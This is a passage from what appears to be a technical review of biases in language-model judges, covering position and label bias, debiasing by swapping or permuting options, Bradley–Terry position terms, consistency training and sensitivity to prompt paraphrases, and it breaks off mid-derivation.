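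The study distinguishes this bias from position sensitivity, which is how often a judge reverses its verdict on two different answers when their order is swapped. When the study swapped real MT-Bench answers and recorded disagreements as ties, 32.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's final verdicts were ties. Some of these may have been ties in both orders, but the figure suggests that order still matters.

Tie options may also explain part of the gap between larger studies. Llama 3.3 70B was inconsistent on 20% of MT-Bench pairs when Shi and colleagues made it pick a winner, but on only 7.7% in the audit, which allowed ties. The two studies used different pairs from the benchmark, which may also account for some of the difference.

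The task can matter as much as the metric. In the audit, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.3% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, close to the average, but on summaries it had the extreme preference for the second position shown above. *DIAL* also lists it among the five most order-sensitive of 21 judges on real user conversations from Chatbot Arena. Summaries of one text resemble each other more than answers from different chatbots do, and the prompt in *BayesJudge* allows only a single letter, with no written reasoning. Either could strengthen the bias, but no experiment has varied them separately for this judge.

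So newer and larger judges often have little net preference for a position, at least on MT-Bench. This is reassuring for average win rates but is much weaker evidence that single verdicts are reliable, especially on close pairs. An evaluator who needs reliable single verdicts should measure how often they reverse on the actual task instead of relying on a published bias score.

### Adding a position term to Bradley–Terry

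In Davidson and Beaver's 1977 extension of the Bradley–Terry model, coming first multiplies an item's odds of winning by a constant. *DIAL* uses the same idea on the logit scale, with a separate constant for each judge:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(a \text{ beats } b) = q_a - q_b + z\beta$$

Here $z$ is 1 if *a* comes first and −1 if it comes second. The judge's position effect, $\beta$, is positive if the judge favors the first answer and negative if it favors the second.

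A single order gives only the sum $q_a - q_b + \beta$. A logit of 1.2 could mean that *a* is better by 1.2, or that the answers are equal and the first position is worth 1.2. The opposite order gives $q_a - q_b - \beta$, and the two together separate quality from position, as in the earlier split. *BayesJudge* derives the same result for a model with ties, where the probability of a tie cancels out of the odds of *a* against *b*.

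As the earlier loop of three models showed, an evaluator can estimate a constant $\beta$ without any swap, even if it always shows the earlier letter first. Suppose A, B and C have qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.8. The logits are then 1.3 for A against B, 1.3 for B against C and 1.8 for A against C. Without a position effect, the first two would add up to the third. They add up to 2.6 instead of 1.8, and the excess of 0.8 is the position effect.

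*DIAL* proves the general rule that the position effect can be estimated if the comparisons contain a loop around which the order terms do not cancel. The shortest such loop is a pair shown in both orders. A common design, in which every model is compared only with one baseline and the baseline is always shown first, contains no loops. The position effect then cannot be distinguished from extra quality in the baseline, however much more data is collected in that order.

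Loops of three or more models reveal the position effect only if quality differences add up, as Bradley–Terry assumes. If a judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A because of their content, the differences would also fail to add up, and the Bradley–Terry model would wrongly count this as an order effect. Direct swaps compare the same two answers, so they can detect the effect without that assumption.

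Judging 2,391 pairs in both orders takes 4,782 calls, while judging them once and repeating 5% in the opposite order takes about 2,511. If the judge typically splits its verdicts between two models about 70 to 30, the 120 extra calls would give an estimate of $\beta$ with a standard error of roughly 0.1 logits, which is small compared with the effects of the most biased judges. The rankings in *DIAL*'s 5% test stayed stable even with eight added artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time.

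*DIAL* also simulated ten models to test the effect of letting position bias vary from pair to pair. In each pair, one model came first 75% of the time. The rank correlation between the estimated and true qualities was about 0.98 when the bias was constant, and fell to 0.93 when it varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 1 logit. The version without a position term did worse at every level of variation.

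Leaving out the position effect also makes predictions worse. When *BayesJudge* refitted its model to human and GPT-4o-mini verdicts on the summaries with the effect fixed at zero, the probability that the model assigned to the verdicts on a typical held-out item fell by about 12%. With simulated data that included a strongly biased judge, it fell by about 41%.

A position term is therefore a good substitute for full swapping when the goal is to rank models, but it is less suitable when each verdict matters. The evaluator can subtract the average position effect from a judge's logit for one pair, but finding the effect's size for that pair requires asking the judge in the other order too.

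### Lists of three or more answers

When a judge picks the best of several answers, each position can have its own effect on the choice. The rotations that Shi and colleagues use cancel these effects if the judge's logit for choosing an answer is the sum of the answer's quality, a bonus for its position, and a constant shared by the whole list. Every answer then gets the same total bonus across the rotations.

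For example, let A, B and C have qualities of 1, 0.6 and 0, and let the three positions add 0.9, 0 and 0.3 to an answer's score. In the order A, B, C, the scores are 1.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so A wins. In the order B, C, A, they are 1.5, 0 and 1.3, so B wins. In the order C, A, B, they are 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9, so A wins. The average scores are 1.4 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.4 for C, which preserves the true differences in quality.

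Shi and colleagues' rule treats the same three verdicts as a tie because the winner changed. Each answer gets a third of a win, including C, which never won. A majority vote would choose A here, but a strong enough position effect can make each answer win once, and then only the underlying probabilities can identify the best one.

Shi and colleagues tested four judges on lists of three. Position consistency was lower than for pairs with every judge:

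| Judge | Two answers | Three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.70 | 0.34 |

Some of this drop comes from the measure itself, because three verdicts have to agree instead of two. A judge that guesses at random and never declares a tie is consistent half the time with two answers and one time in nine with three. GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed to give a usable verdict on 12% of the lists. With three answers, the fairness measure groups all positions after the first, so it cannot distinguish a preference for the middle from a preference for the end.

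The alternative is to split the list into pairs and judge each pair in both orders. Feng and colleagues do this with six answers, which makes 15 pairs and takes 30 calls, compared with six for the rotations. The extra calls can show that a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in both orders. Such a judge passes every swap test but has no coherent ranking, and swapping cannot fix this because position did not cause it. Feng and colleagues measure the problem by counting how many verdicts would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

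### Training judges to give the same verdict

Developers can also try to remove the order effect from the judge itself. In *J1* (2025), Whitehouse and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train judges to reason before they decide. The training data contain each pair in both orders, and the judge receives a consistency reward only if it picks the correct answer both times. If this works well enough, the evaluator can later call the judge only once per pair.

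The reward must require correct verdicts, because a judge rewarded only for agreement between its two verdicts could earn the full reward by always choosing the longer answer. But even a reward for being right in both orders can raise consistency without raising accuracy. For example, a judge might initially judge 60 of 100 pairs correctly in both orders and pick whichever answer comes first in the other 40. After training, it still can't identify the right answer in those 40 pairs, but it now picks the longer one in both orders, which happens to be correct for half of them.

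| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both orders | 60% | 100% |
| Correct in both orders | 60% | 80% |
| Average accuracy in one order | 80% | 80% |

On the pairs it can't solve, the judge never earns the reward by following position, earns it a quarter of the time by guessing independently in each order, and earns it half the time by sticking to any feature of the answers. The reward therefore encourages the judge to replace position bias with another bias that survives a swap. If the longer answer is correct in more than half of the training pairs, the incentive to favor length is stronger, and the judge may keep preferring longer answers where length is misleading. In this example, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders, a common test of judges, would rise by 20 points even though the judge has learned nothing about quality.

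Among existing judges, the more consistent ones tend to be more accurate. Feng and colleagues compared 13 models and found that their consistency ranking correlated with accuracy at 0.80 on LLMBar and 0.89 on RewardBench 2. This is probably because better judges detect larger differences between answers, so the position effect reverses fewer of their verdicts. Training a judge directly for consistency need not improve its ability to detect those differences, and the correlation could weaken once developers optimize for consistency.

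Among the judges Norman and colleagues tested, the more consistent judge was not always the more accurate one. GPT-5.4 changed 10.5% of its JudgeBench verdicts after a swap and Minimax M2.7 changed 15.6%, yet Minimax picked the correct answer more often, in 87% of cases against 81%. Better prompts can also improve consistency without improving accuracy. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies*, asking for step-by-step reasoning and scores on several criteria reduced the number of ties after swapping for both Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's agreement with human verdicts rose from 58.8% to 69.5%, while Gemini's went from 66.7% to 65.5%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A developer who trains a judge for consistency should therefore check its accuracy separately, on pairs where the better answer is sometimes the shorter or plainer one.

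## Permuting option labels and rating scales

A judge that chooses among four options usually sees them labeled A, B, C and D, and it can favor a particular letter or a particular position in the list. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose D on 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as chance would predict. D was also the last option, so the developers could not tell from the counts whether the system favored the letter or the position. They then asked each question three times, assigning the option texts to the letters in a different order each time, and took a majority vote. On a development set, accuracy rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, although only two answers changed.

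Moving the texts cancels any constant preference for a letter or a position, just as swapping two labeled answers does. Telling letter preferences from position preferences still matters for remedies that change only the letters or only the positions, and for predicting when a bias will come back.

### Letters and positions

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on benchmarks including MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They then moved every correct answer to the same letter and measured accuracy again. Llama-30B, an early open model from Meta, scored 53.1% on the original questions, 68.2% when every correct answer was at A, and 41.2% when every correct answer was at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 14 points higher than Llama-30B on the original questions but lower when every correct answer was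 at A.

One way to measure the bias is to calculate how often a model is right when the correct answer is at A, at B and so on, then take the standard deviation of these rates. An unbiased model would score close to zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 5.5 points on this measure on MMLU.

Two ablations, experiments that each remove one possible cause, separated the effect of the letters from the effect of their positions. In the first, the researchers shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Letters no longer indicated positions, so any remaining imbalance between them had to come from the letters themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell only from 5.5 to 5.1. In the second, they removed the letters and had the model write out the option it chose. The score fell to 1.0, so most of this model's bias was label bias.

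Results for other models were less clear. Removing the symbols lowered llama-30B's score only from 8.5 to 7.0 and raised Llama 2 13B's from 7.5 to 9.6. The second ablation also changed how the researchers scored the open models, because they had to compare the length-adjusted probabilities of whole option texts instead of the probabilities of single letters. Average accuracy on MMLU fell by 2.1 points, which makes removing the symbols a poor remedy.

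Using different symbols doesn't reliably help either. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried this in *SATA-BENCH* on questions with several correct answers. For three models, the average imbalance rose from 7.4 to 10.2 with numbers and to 11.6 with lowercase letters.

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models, moving all the correct answers to one letter at a time. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's accuracy at its best and worst letters. For llama-30B, the gap was 27 points.

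| Model | English, answer only | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step | Arabic, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

The gap is usually smaller in larger models and with written reasoning, and Li and colleagues found almost none in models that produce a long chain of reasoning before answering. But GPT-5.2's gap of 20.8 points in Chinese shows that a good result in English may not hold in other languages. The small gaps may also be partly due to MMLU having become easy. A model that knows the answer will pick it whatever its letter, so the test provides little evidence about questions on which the model is unsure.

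### Averaging over all orders or a few

The standard remedy is to average the probability that the judge gives each option's content, either over all *n*! orders or over the *n* cyclic shifts, a method known as cyclic permutation. If the contents are w, x, y and z, the four shifts are

wxyz, xyzw, yzwx, zwxy

Each answer's text appears once at each letter. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) uses a four-order design of this kind for 18 open models instead of asking each exam question in all 24 possible orders. For the 20 older models, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found that cyclic permutation lowered the imbalance on MMLU by 8.7 points on average and raised accuracy by 4.9.

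The weakness of cyclic shifts is that they keep most neighbors together. Here x comes directly after w in three of the four orders, and y never does. If w is so weak that the next option looks better by contrast, x keeps an unearned advantage over y. Another set of four orders solves the problem at no extra cost:

wxzy, xywz, yzxw, zwyx

Here each content still appears under each letter once, and it also directly follows every other content exactly once. How much this matters in practice is unclear. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues got similar results with other sets of orders that paired each letter with each content once.

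### PriDe: estimating the label preference and dividing it out

Even four calls per question are expensive on a large benchmark. PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation", is a cheaper method that Zheng, Zhou and colleagues proposed. It assumes that a judge's probability for a letter is the product of two things, a fixed preference for the letter and a belief about the content next to it:

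$$P(\text{letter } i \mid \text{order } I) = \frac{\pi_i \, b_{I(i)}}{Z_I}$$

Here the prior $\pi_i$ is the preference for letter $i$, $b_{I(i)}$ is the belief that the content at that letter is correct, and $Z_I$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

First, the evaluator asks a small sample of questions in all *n* cyclic orders and, for each question, averages the logarithm of each letter's probability over those orders. Each letter is paired with each option's content once, so the beliefs and the $Z_I$ terms together add the same amount to every letter's average, and only the prior differs between letters. Exponentiating the averages and rescaling them to sum to one gives the prior for that question.

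Suppose a judge has priors of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 for the letters A to D, and beliefs of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 in the contents w, x, y and z. The evaluator sees neither set of numbers, only these probabilities:

| Order | A | B | C | D | Judge picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wxyz | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.35 | w |
| xyzw | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.14 | z |
| yzwx | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.05 | z |
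| zwxy | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.03 | z |
| Estimated prior | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | |

The last row is the rescaled geometric mean of each column, and it recovers the prior exactly. Averaging the probabilities directly also picks z but, as with two answers, shrinks its lead, giving z a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.60.

The evaluator then averages the priors from the sample and asks every other question only once. Suppose the judge gives A to D probabilities of 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.25 on a new question. Dividing by the priors gives 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0, which become 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 when rescaled to sum to 1. The corrected answer is D, although the judge preferred A by a wide margin.

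If 5% of the questions go into the sample, the whole procedure takes 15% more calls than asking each question once. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, this version of PriDe reduced the imbalance by 5.6 points on average, compared with 8.6 for full cyclic permutation, but raised accuracy by only 1.3 points, compared with 5.7. Asking in several orders probably also averages out reactions peculiar to one question, which a shared prior can't do.

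The method assumes that letter and content act independently and that the prior is similar across questions. Both assumptions can fail, for example if a judge favors A only on questions it can't answer. Suppose it can answer a question and, with no label bias, gives options A to D probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Dividing by the priors above gives 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so the correction replaces the right answer, A, with D. PriDe increased the imbalance of Llama 2 70B from 4.1 to 5.7 on MMLU and from 2.3 to 5.2 on ARC-Challenge.

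PriDe also needs probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers estimated them by sampling 100 answers per prompt. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes that permuting the options is the only workable remedy when a model returns just text.

### The order of scores and criteria

Single-answer grading has no answers to swap, but the prompt often lists what each score means, from "Score 1" to "Score 5". The judge picks one entry from this list, much as in a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* examines this setup with six open-weight judges and four datasets of chatbot answers, stories and summaries.

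The judges scored each text with the list of scores in ten orders, five rotations and five reversed rotations. Each score appeared twice in each position, so a judge that gave a text the same score in every order would pick each position 20% of the time. On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position in 31.4% of cases and the first in 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first more often, at 27.8% against 16.8% for the last, while GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20%.

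In this design each number moves together with its description, so a judge that favors 4 will favor it in every order, and averaging won't remove that bias. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) instead keeps the numbers in place and reverses their verbal labels when it gives language models a survey scale. Once the answers are mapped back, a preference for high numbers cancels across the two versions, but a preference for the middle of the scale doesn't, because the middle means the same thing in both.

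When a prompt asks for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. The effect was significant in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. In the most extreme case, moving a criterion changed Qwen3.5-9B's average score by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Rotating the score entries would not remove this effect, so an evaluator has to permute the criteria too.

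The study compared ten different orders of the score entries with ten repeats of one order to test whether permutation brings scores closer to human ratings. The different orders gave a clearly higher correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly for judges with a strong bias. Random orders worked about as well as exactly balanced ones. Three balanced orders achieved 70% of the total improvement and five achieved 87%, while repeating the same order ten times achieved only 8%.

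Switching from one order to balanced orders also changed which of four answers scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. For GPT-OSS-120B, the top answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts, even though the model had almost no net preference for a position. Some of these changes may come from breaking ties, since whole-number scores from one order often tie and averages over ten orders seldom do.

Changes to the prompt helped less. Telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect, and step-by-step checking reduced the position effect by 8%. Two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-OSS-20B's bias on the stories fell between low and medium reasoning effort, then rose again at high effort. Reasoning models were nearly immune on MMLU, but this may not extend to ratings, where no calculation or recalled fact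 settles the answer.

### Training on permuted options

In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train a model to give the same answer whatever the order of the options. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to one prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. The permutation-aware version puts the responses to all orders of a question's options into one group, so a response that succeeds only because of a favorable order is compared with responses to the other orders.

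For multiple-choice questions, the researchers use the four cyclic orders plus a full reversal, which breaks up some of the fixed neighbors. They sample eight responses per order, or 40 per question. For pairs of answers, they use both orders. A correct response earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Multiple-choice responses also earn a point for matching the most common choice in the group and lose a point otherwise.

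The table shows accuracy and position consistency on MT-Bench pairs. Ordinary GRPO had the same training budget but treated each order as a separate question.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B consistency | Qwen3-32B accuracy | Qwen3-32B consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.6% | 25.2% | 78.5% | 83.4% |
| PriDe | 65.6% | 46.2% | 77.2% | 86.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 75.7% | 80.6% | 81.0% | 90.6% |
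| Permutation-aware GRPO | 77.6% | 88.0% | 81.4% | 91.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning on the task. Comparing across orders adds less, especially for the larger model, though it added more on some harder tests. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-8B's majority choice over all 24 orders was correct for 43.8% of questions after ordinary GRPO and 56.7% after the permutation-aware version.

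When the most common choice is wrong, the reward doesn't favor correct responses. A correct response gains 1 point for accuracy and loses 1 for disagreeing with the common choice, while a response that repeats the error loses 1 for inaccuracy and gains 1 for agreeing. Both total zero, apart from small terms for length and format. *J1* avoids this tie by giving its consistency reward only when the judge is right in both orders.

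The researchers also tested the trained Llama model with letters and positions changed separately. On JudgeBench, it made the same choice in 79.0% of cases when only the letters changed, but in 45.5% when only the order changed. Letters mattered less than positions here, unlike in the 2023 tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On PreferenceBench, another set of answer pairs, consistency was 87.2% under the usual swap, where the first answer is always labelled A. It fell to 62.8% when only the letters changed and 66.9% when only the order changed. The model had learned to ignore the combined change it saw in training, but this carried over only partly to each change alone.

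### When nothing remains after averaging

In all these cases the judge had some information about the right answer. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) studies a use of language models where this was in doubt. Researchers had been giving models opinion surveys and comparing the answers with those of human groups to find out whose views a model represents. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, and recorded the probability of each answer letter.

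Before averaging over answer orders, larger models spread their probability more evenly over the answers, while many small ones put most of it on A. Averaging over all possible orders, or over a sample where there were too many, removed these differences among base models, which have learned only to predict text. Their answers were then close to uniform, whatever the model's size or the question. For example, most people say no when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months, but the base models' averaged answers were split about evenly.

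For example, suppose a model picks A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth each, regardless of the content. Over four cyclic orders, every answer gets (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.125) / 4 = 25%. Symmetrization removes the label bias and reveals that the responses contained no other signal, but it cannot create one.

The uniform result also complicates comparisons with people, because a model that answers at random appears to represent whichever group's answers are most evenly split. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in several surveys and argue that it explains some earlier findings about which groups models resemble.

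Averages alone can't distinguish a model that always picks the first option from one that rates all options equally good. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) calls this problem "position lock" and looks for it in forced choices between two options. The raw counts for each letter and position show the difference, so evaluators should report them alongside the averages.

Models trained to follow instructions gave more varied answers than base models, but their answers weren't much more like people's. GPT-4 came closest to the census, yet its averaged answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform split on only 6 of the 25 questions. The test by Li and colleagues doesn't show whether newer models do better, because it used MMLU questions, which have right answers, unlike survey questions about a respondent's life. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with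 the QQ Equality* (2026) still warns that an instruction-tuned model's probabilities in a forced choice may contain no usable distribution.

Some evidence suggests that recent chat models do have preferences that remain after averaging over option orders. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* put 18 value dilemmas to eight models, first in the original language and then in English. The models clearly favored particular options, generally more strongly in English. But translation alone reversed between two and six of the choices, so even a preference that persists through every reordering can depend on how the evaluator words the question.

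## Averaging over paraphrases

An evaluator can reword either the judge's instructions or the answers under review. Rewording the instructions shows whether a verdict depends on the evaluator's phrasing. For example, *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) compares the question "Is the response understandable?" with a version that asks whether the response is clear and easy to comprehend. Averaging the verdicts over such versions should cancel part of the wording's effect.

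Rewording the answers hides their authors' style, so the judge can't favor it. This is riskier because a rewrite can also change an answer's quality.

### Why paraphrases are harder than swaps

Unlike the order of two answers, which has only two possibilities, the wording of an instruction has no complete list of alternatives. In practice, an average over paraphrases therefore covers only the few wordings that somebody wrote.

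Whether two wordings are equivalent is also a matter of judgment. Subasic and colleagues note that "clear and easy to comprehend" may hint at a higher standard than "understandable". Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report in *JudgeSense* that one paraphrase in an earlier version of their benchmark even reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which made every judge look less consistent than it was. They now check automatically that paired instructions request the same labels in the same direction, but nobody independently rated whether the 40 pairs ask for the same judgment.

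The average also depends on who writes the variants. Subasic and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus, so their variants may share patterns typical of that model, which averaging would not remove. *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (2025) compares prompts from 15 people with prompts from 15 language models. An evaluator who wants varied wording should probably use several writers.

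### The Prompt Lottery study

Subasic and colleagues measured how much a judge's verdicts change when only the wording of its instructions changes. Their six families of judge prompts cover dialogue quality, answer correctness, whether answers follow from the evidence provided, general response quality, summary quality, and agreement in content with a reference text. They paired these families with 12 datasets in 33 configurations and ran each configuration with five models and five prompts, for a total of 825 conditions.

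The five prompts were an original and four paraphrases. Human annotators reviewed the paraphrases, and three language models rated the similarity of each pair at 79% to 84% on average. A program that compares meanings gave an average similarity of 0.93 out of 1, although the prompts shared relatively few words. Three annotators also scored each pair on whether both prompts required the same evaluation task, and the average was 76 out of 100. These results are good evidence that the prompts were similar, but there could still be real differences in meaning.

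The study measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the human baseline, ten annotators rated 650 items under the different wordings. For the repeat-run baselines, the researchers gave each model the same prompt five times.

| What varied | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with almost no random sampling | 0.89 |
| The wording and the human annotator | 0.80 |
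| The wording, with almost no random sampling | 0.40 |
| Nothing, with ordinary random sampling (temperature 0.7) | 0.39 |

The 0.40 comes from the study's table of agreement by judge family and model. The text instead gives 0.24, with 0.21 for yes/no tasks and 0.28 for graded ones. These figures don't match the table, where yes/no tasks range from 0.26 to 0.39. Either way, agreement was far below 0.89 and the human baseline. But the human baseline may be less comparable because the researchers normalized it to a scale from 0 to 1. If they rescaled it from a range of −1 to 1, it corresponds to an ordinary kappa of 0.60.

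In the last two rows, rewording the prompt changed the verdicts about as much as random sampling did. An evaluator who already samples at that temperature may therefore see little extra disagreement from paraphrases.

Agreement was highest, at 0.69, when the judge checked whether an answer followed from given evidence, and only 0.28 for general response quality. The prompt that correlated best with human scores differed between datasets and beat the original by at most 0.02, so evaluators can't easily avoid the problem by searching for one good prompt.

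The researchers also used the five prompts to rank four models on 100 samples per task, repeating this on three sets of samples.

| Task | Rank correlation between prompts | Rank positions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| General quality, everyday dialogue | 1.00 | 0% |
| Quality, topical dialogue | 0.83 | 10% |
| General quality, persona-based dialogue | 0.80 | 10% |
| Summary quality | 0.64 | 40% |
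| Correctness of answers | 0.18 | 43.3% |

On correctness, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to fourth, even though judges agreed more across wordings on correctness (kappa 0.47) than on general quality. Kappa and rank stability measure different things. If one wording makes a judge a point stricter with every answer, kappa falls but the ranking stays the same. Conversely, a few changed verdicts can reorder four models that are almost equally accurate.

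### Combining the five verdicts

On the three datasets with human scores, the average over five prompts correlated with those scores at 0.54 to 0.55, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the best single prompt. Subasic and colleagues got higher correlations, 0.55 to 0.63, by accepting a score only if more than half of the prompts produced it. However, this rule seems to leave out the cases without a majority, which are probably the hardest. When the researchers used the average for those cases, the combined rule beat plain averaging on only one of the three datasets.

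Five prompts cost five times as much as one, so the researchers trained a small language model to predict when the first verdict would match the majority of all five. The evaluator runs the other four prompts only when the model predicts a mismatch. This method reproduced 86% of the decisions from full aggregation, compared with 44% for a single prompt, and used an estimated two calls per case.

That estimate looks optimistic. The classifier recognizes 69% of the cases in which one prompt is enough, but the calculation uses that figure as the share of all cases that need only one call. On graded tasks, the first verdict matched the majority in only 44% of cases, so with the classifier's reported error rates, the average would be about three calls.

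The study also did not compare five paraphrases with five samples from one prompt. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit may come from asking repeatedly rather than from varying the words.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported for language models comes from how researchers score them. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of each prompt. They scored the multiple-choice answers both by picking the option to which the model gave the highest probability and by having an LLM judge compare the model's written answer with the correct one.

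On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of the small open model Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the first method. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, compared with half a point under the LLM judge. With the judge, the average rank correlation between prompts for four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a program that recognized equivalent expressions was as stable as the judge, so the improvement doesn't require a language model.

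Human graders also found that some of the sensitivity was real. They checked 12 answers to each question, one per prompt version, and found both right and wrong answers on 27% of the questions.

This doesn't contradict the Prompt Lottery study, because Hua and colleagues reworded the prompts given to the models being tested, not the judge's instructions. Their judge was also given the correct answer. A judge that is stable when matching answers to a key can still be unstable when rating something like coherence.

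Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges 880 items under two wordings, and repeated the prompts to measure how often each judge disagreed with itself when the wording stayed the same. Agreement across wordings was lower than agreement on repeats by 18.1 percentage points for summary coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better answer and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage.

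The coherence task used a five-point scale, while the others had two options. Merging the five scores into "high" and "low" reduced the loss on coherence to 7.4 points, so more than half of the original loss came from the width of the scale. This partly supports the argument that scoring inflates sensitivity. But two options don't guarantee stability, since the yes/no questions about dialogue in the Prompt Lottery study also had low agreement. A single prompt is probably safest when the judge makes a yes/no comparison with a known answer.

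The subtraction can hide sensitivity in a noisy judge. Through the ordinary interface, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same coherence score on 99.8% of repeats, and rewording lowered agreement by 20.6 points. When the researchers ran it inside an agent program, its repeat agreement fell to 68.4%, and the measured drop from rewording shrank to 12.4 points. Haiku was less consistent in the agent program, both on repeats and across rewordings, but the smaller drop made it look less sensitive to wording.

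It is unclear how much larger models help. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the internal effects of prompt changes in 50 open models and found less sensitivity in larger ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared the verdicts of three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and found no consistent improvement with size.

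### Rewording the answers

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, reworded answers to stop judges from favoring their own. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts, gave their reasons, and judged their own answers against those of other models. The questions had known answers, so the researchers could identify cases where a judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right.

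Another model replaced two words in each judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges then recognized their own answers less often and chose the correct rival answer more often. Two checks showed that most of this effect came from hiding who wrote the answer, not from making it worse. Human raters found the original and edited versions equal in quality on 500 examples, and the same edits changed verdicts much less when the judge was comparing two other models' answers.

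The researchers then had the judge paraphrase its rival's entire answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. They conclude that without differences in style, the judges favored the answer they agreed with. The full rewrite may also have weakened the rival's reasoning, which is harder to rule out than damage from two synonyms. Researchers can check paraphrased code more strictly, because they can run both versions. Mahbub and Feng restyled code without changing its results on any test case, and self-preference fell again.

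*Beyond the Surface* (2025) also reports that rewriting answers in a different style partially reduced its measure of self-preference, from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5 7B.

Paraphrasing can also make a judge less accurate. For *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) used a language model to paraphrase both the questions and the answers in RewardBench. An ordinary reward model's accuracy at picking the better answer then fell by 4.9 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the category. The researchers warn that the paraphrases may not preserve meaning perfectly, so some of the changed verdicts may have been correct.

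They also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On ordinary chat, this reduced the drop in accuracy caused by paraphrasing from 5.0 to 1.4 points, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. On reasoning problems, the drop caused by paraphrasing grew slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5 points. Small changes in wording may matter more there because they can make a correct step wrong.

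Checking the rewrites with another model doesn't fully solve this problem. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) used summarized and expanded versions of passages, keeping only those that Gemini 2.5 Flash found had the same meaning as the original. Relevance judges still tended to rate short passages lower. That is a bias only if the summaries kept every detail a searcher needed.

Averaging over several rewrites doesn't undo a change that the rewriter makes every time. If it always turns "the drug probably lowers blood pressure" into "the drug lowers blood pressure", the average score doesn't reflect the author's caution. And if one model writes all the rewrites, every answer takes on that model's style, which a judge related to that model may prefer.

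### Why more judgments add so little

Suppose an evaluator averages *k* judgments. Each has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the sum contains *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, so the variance of the average error is

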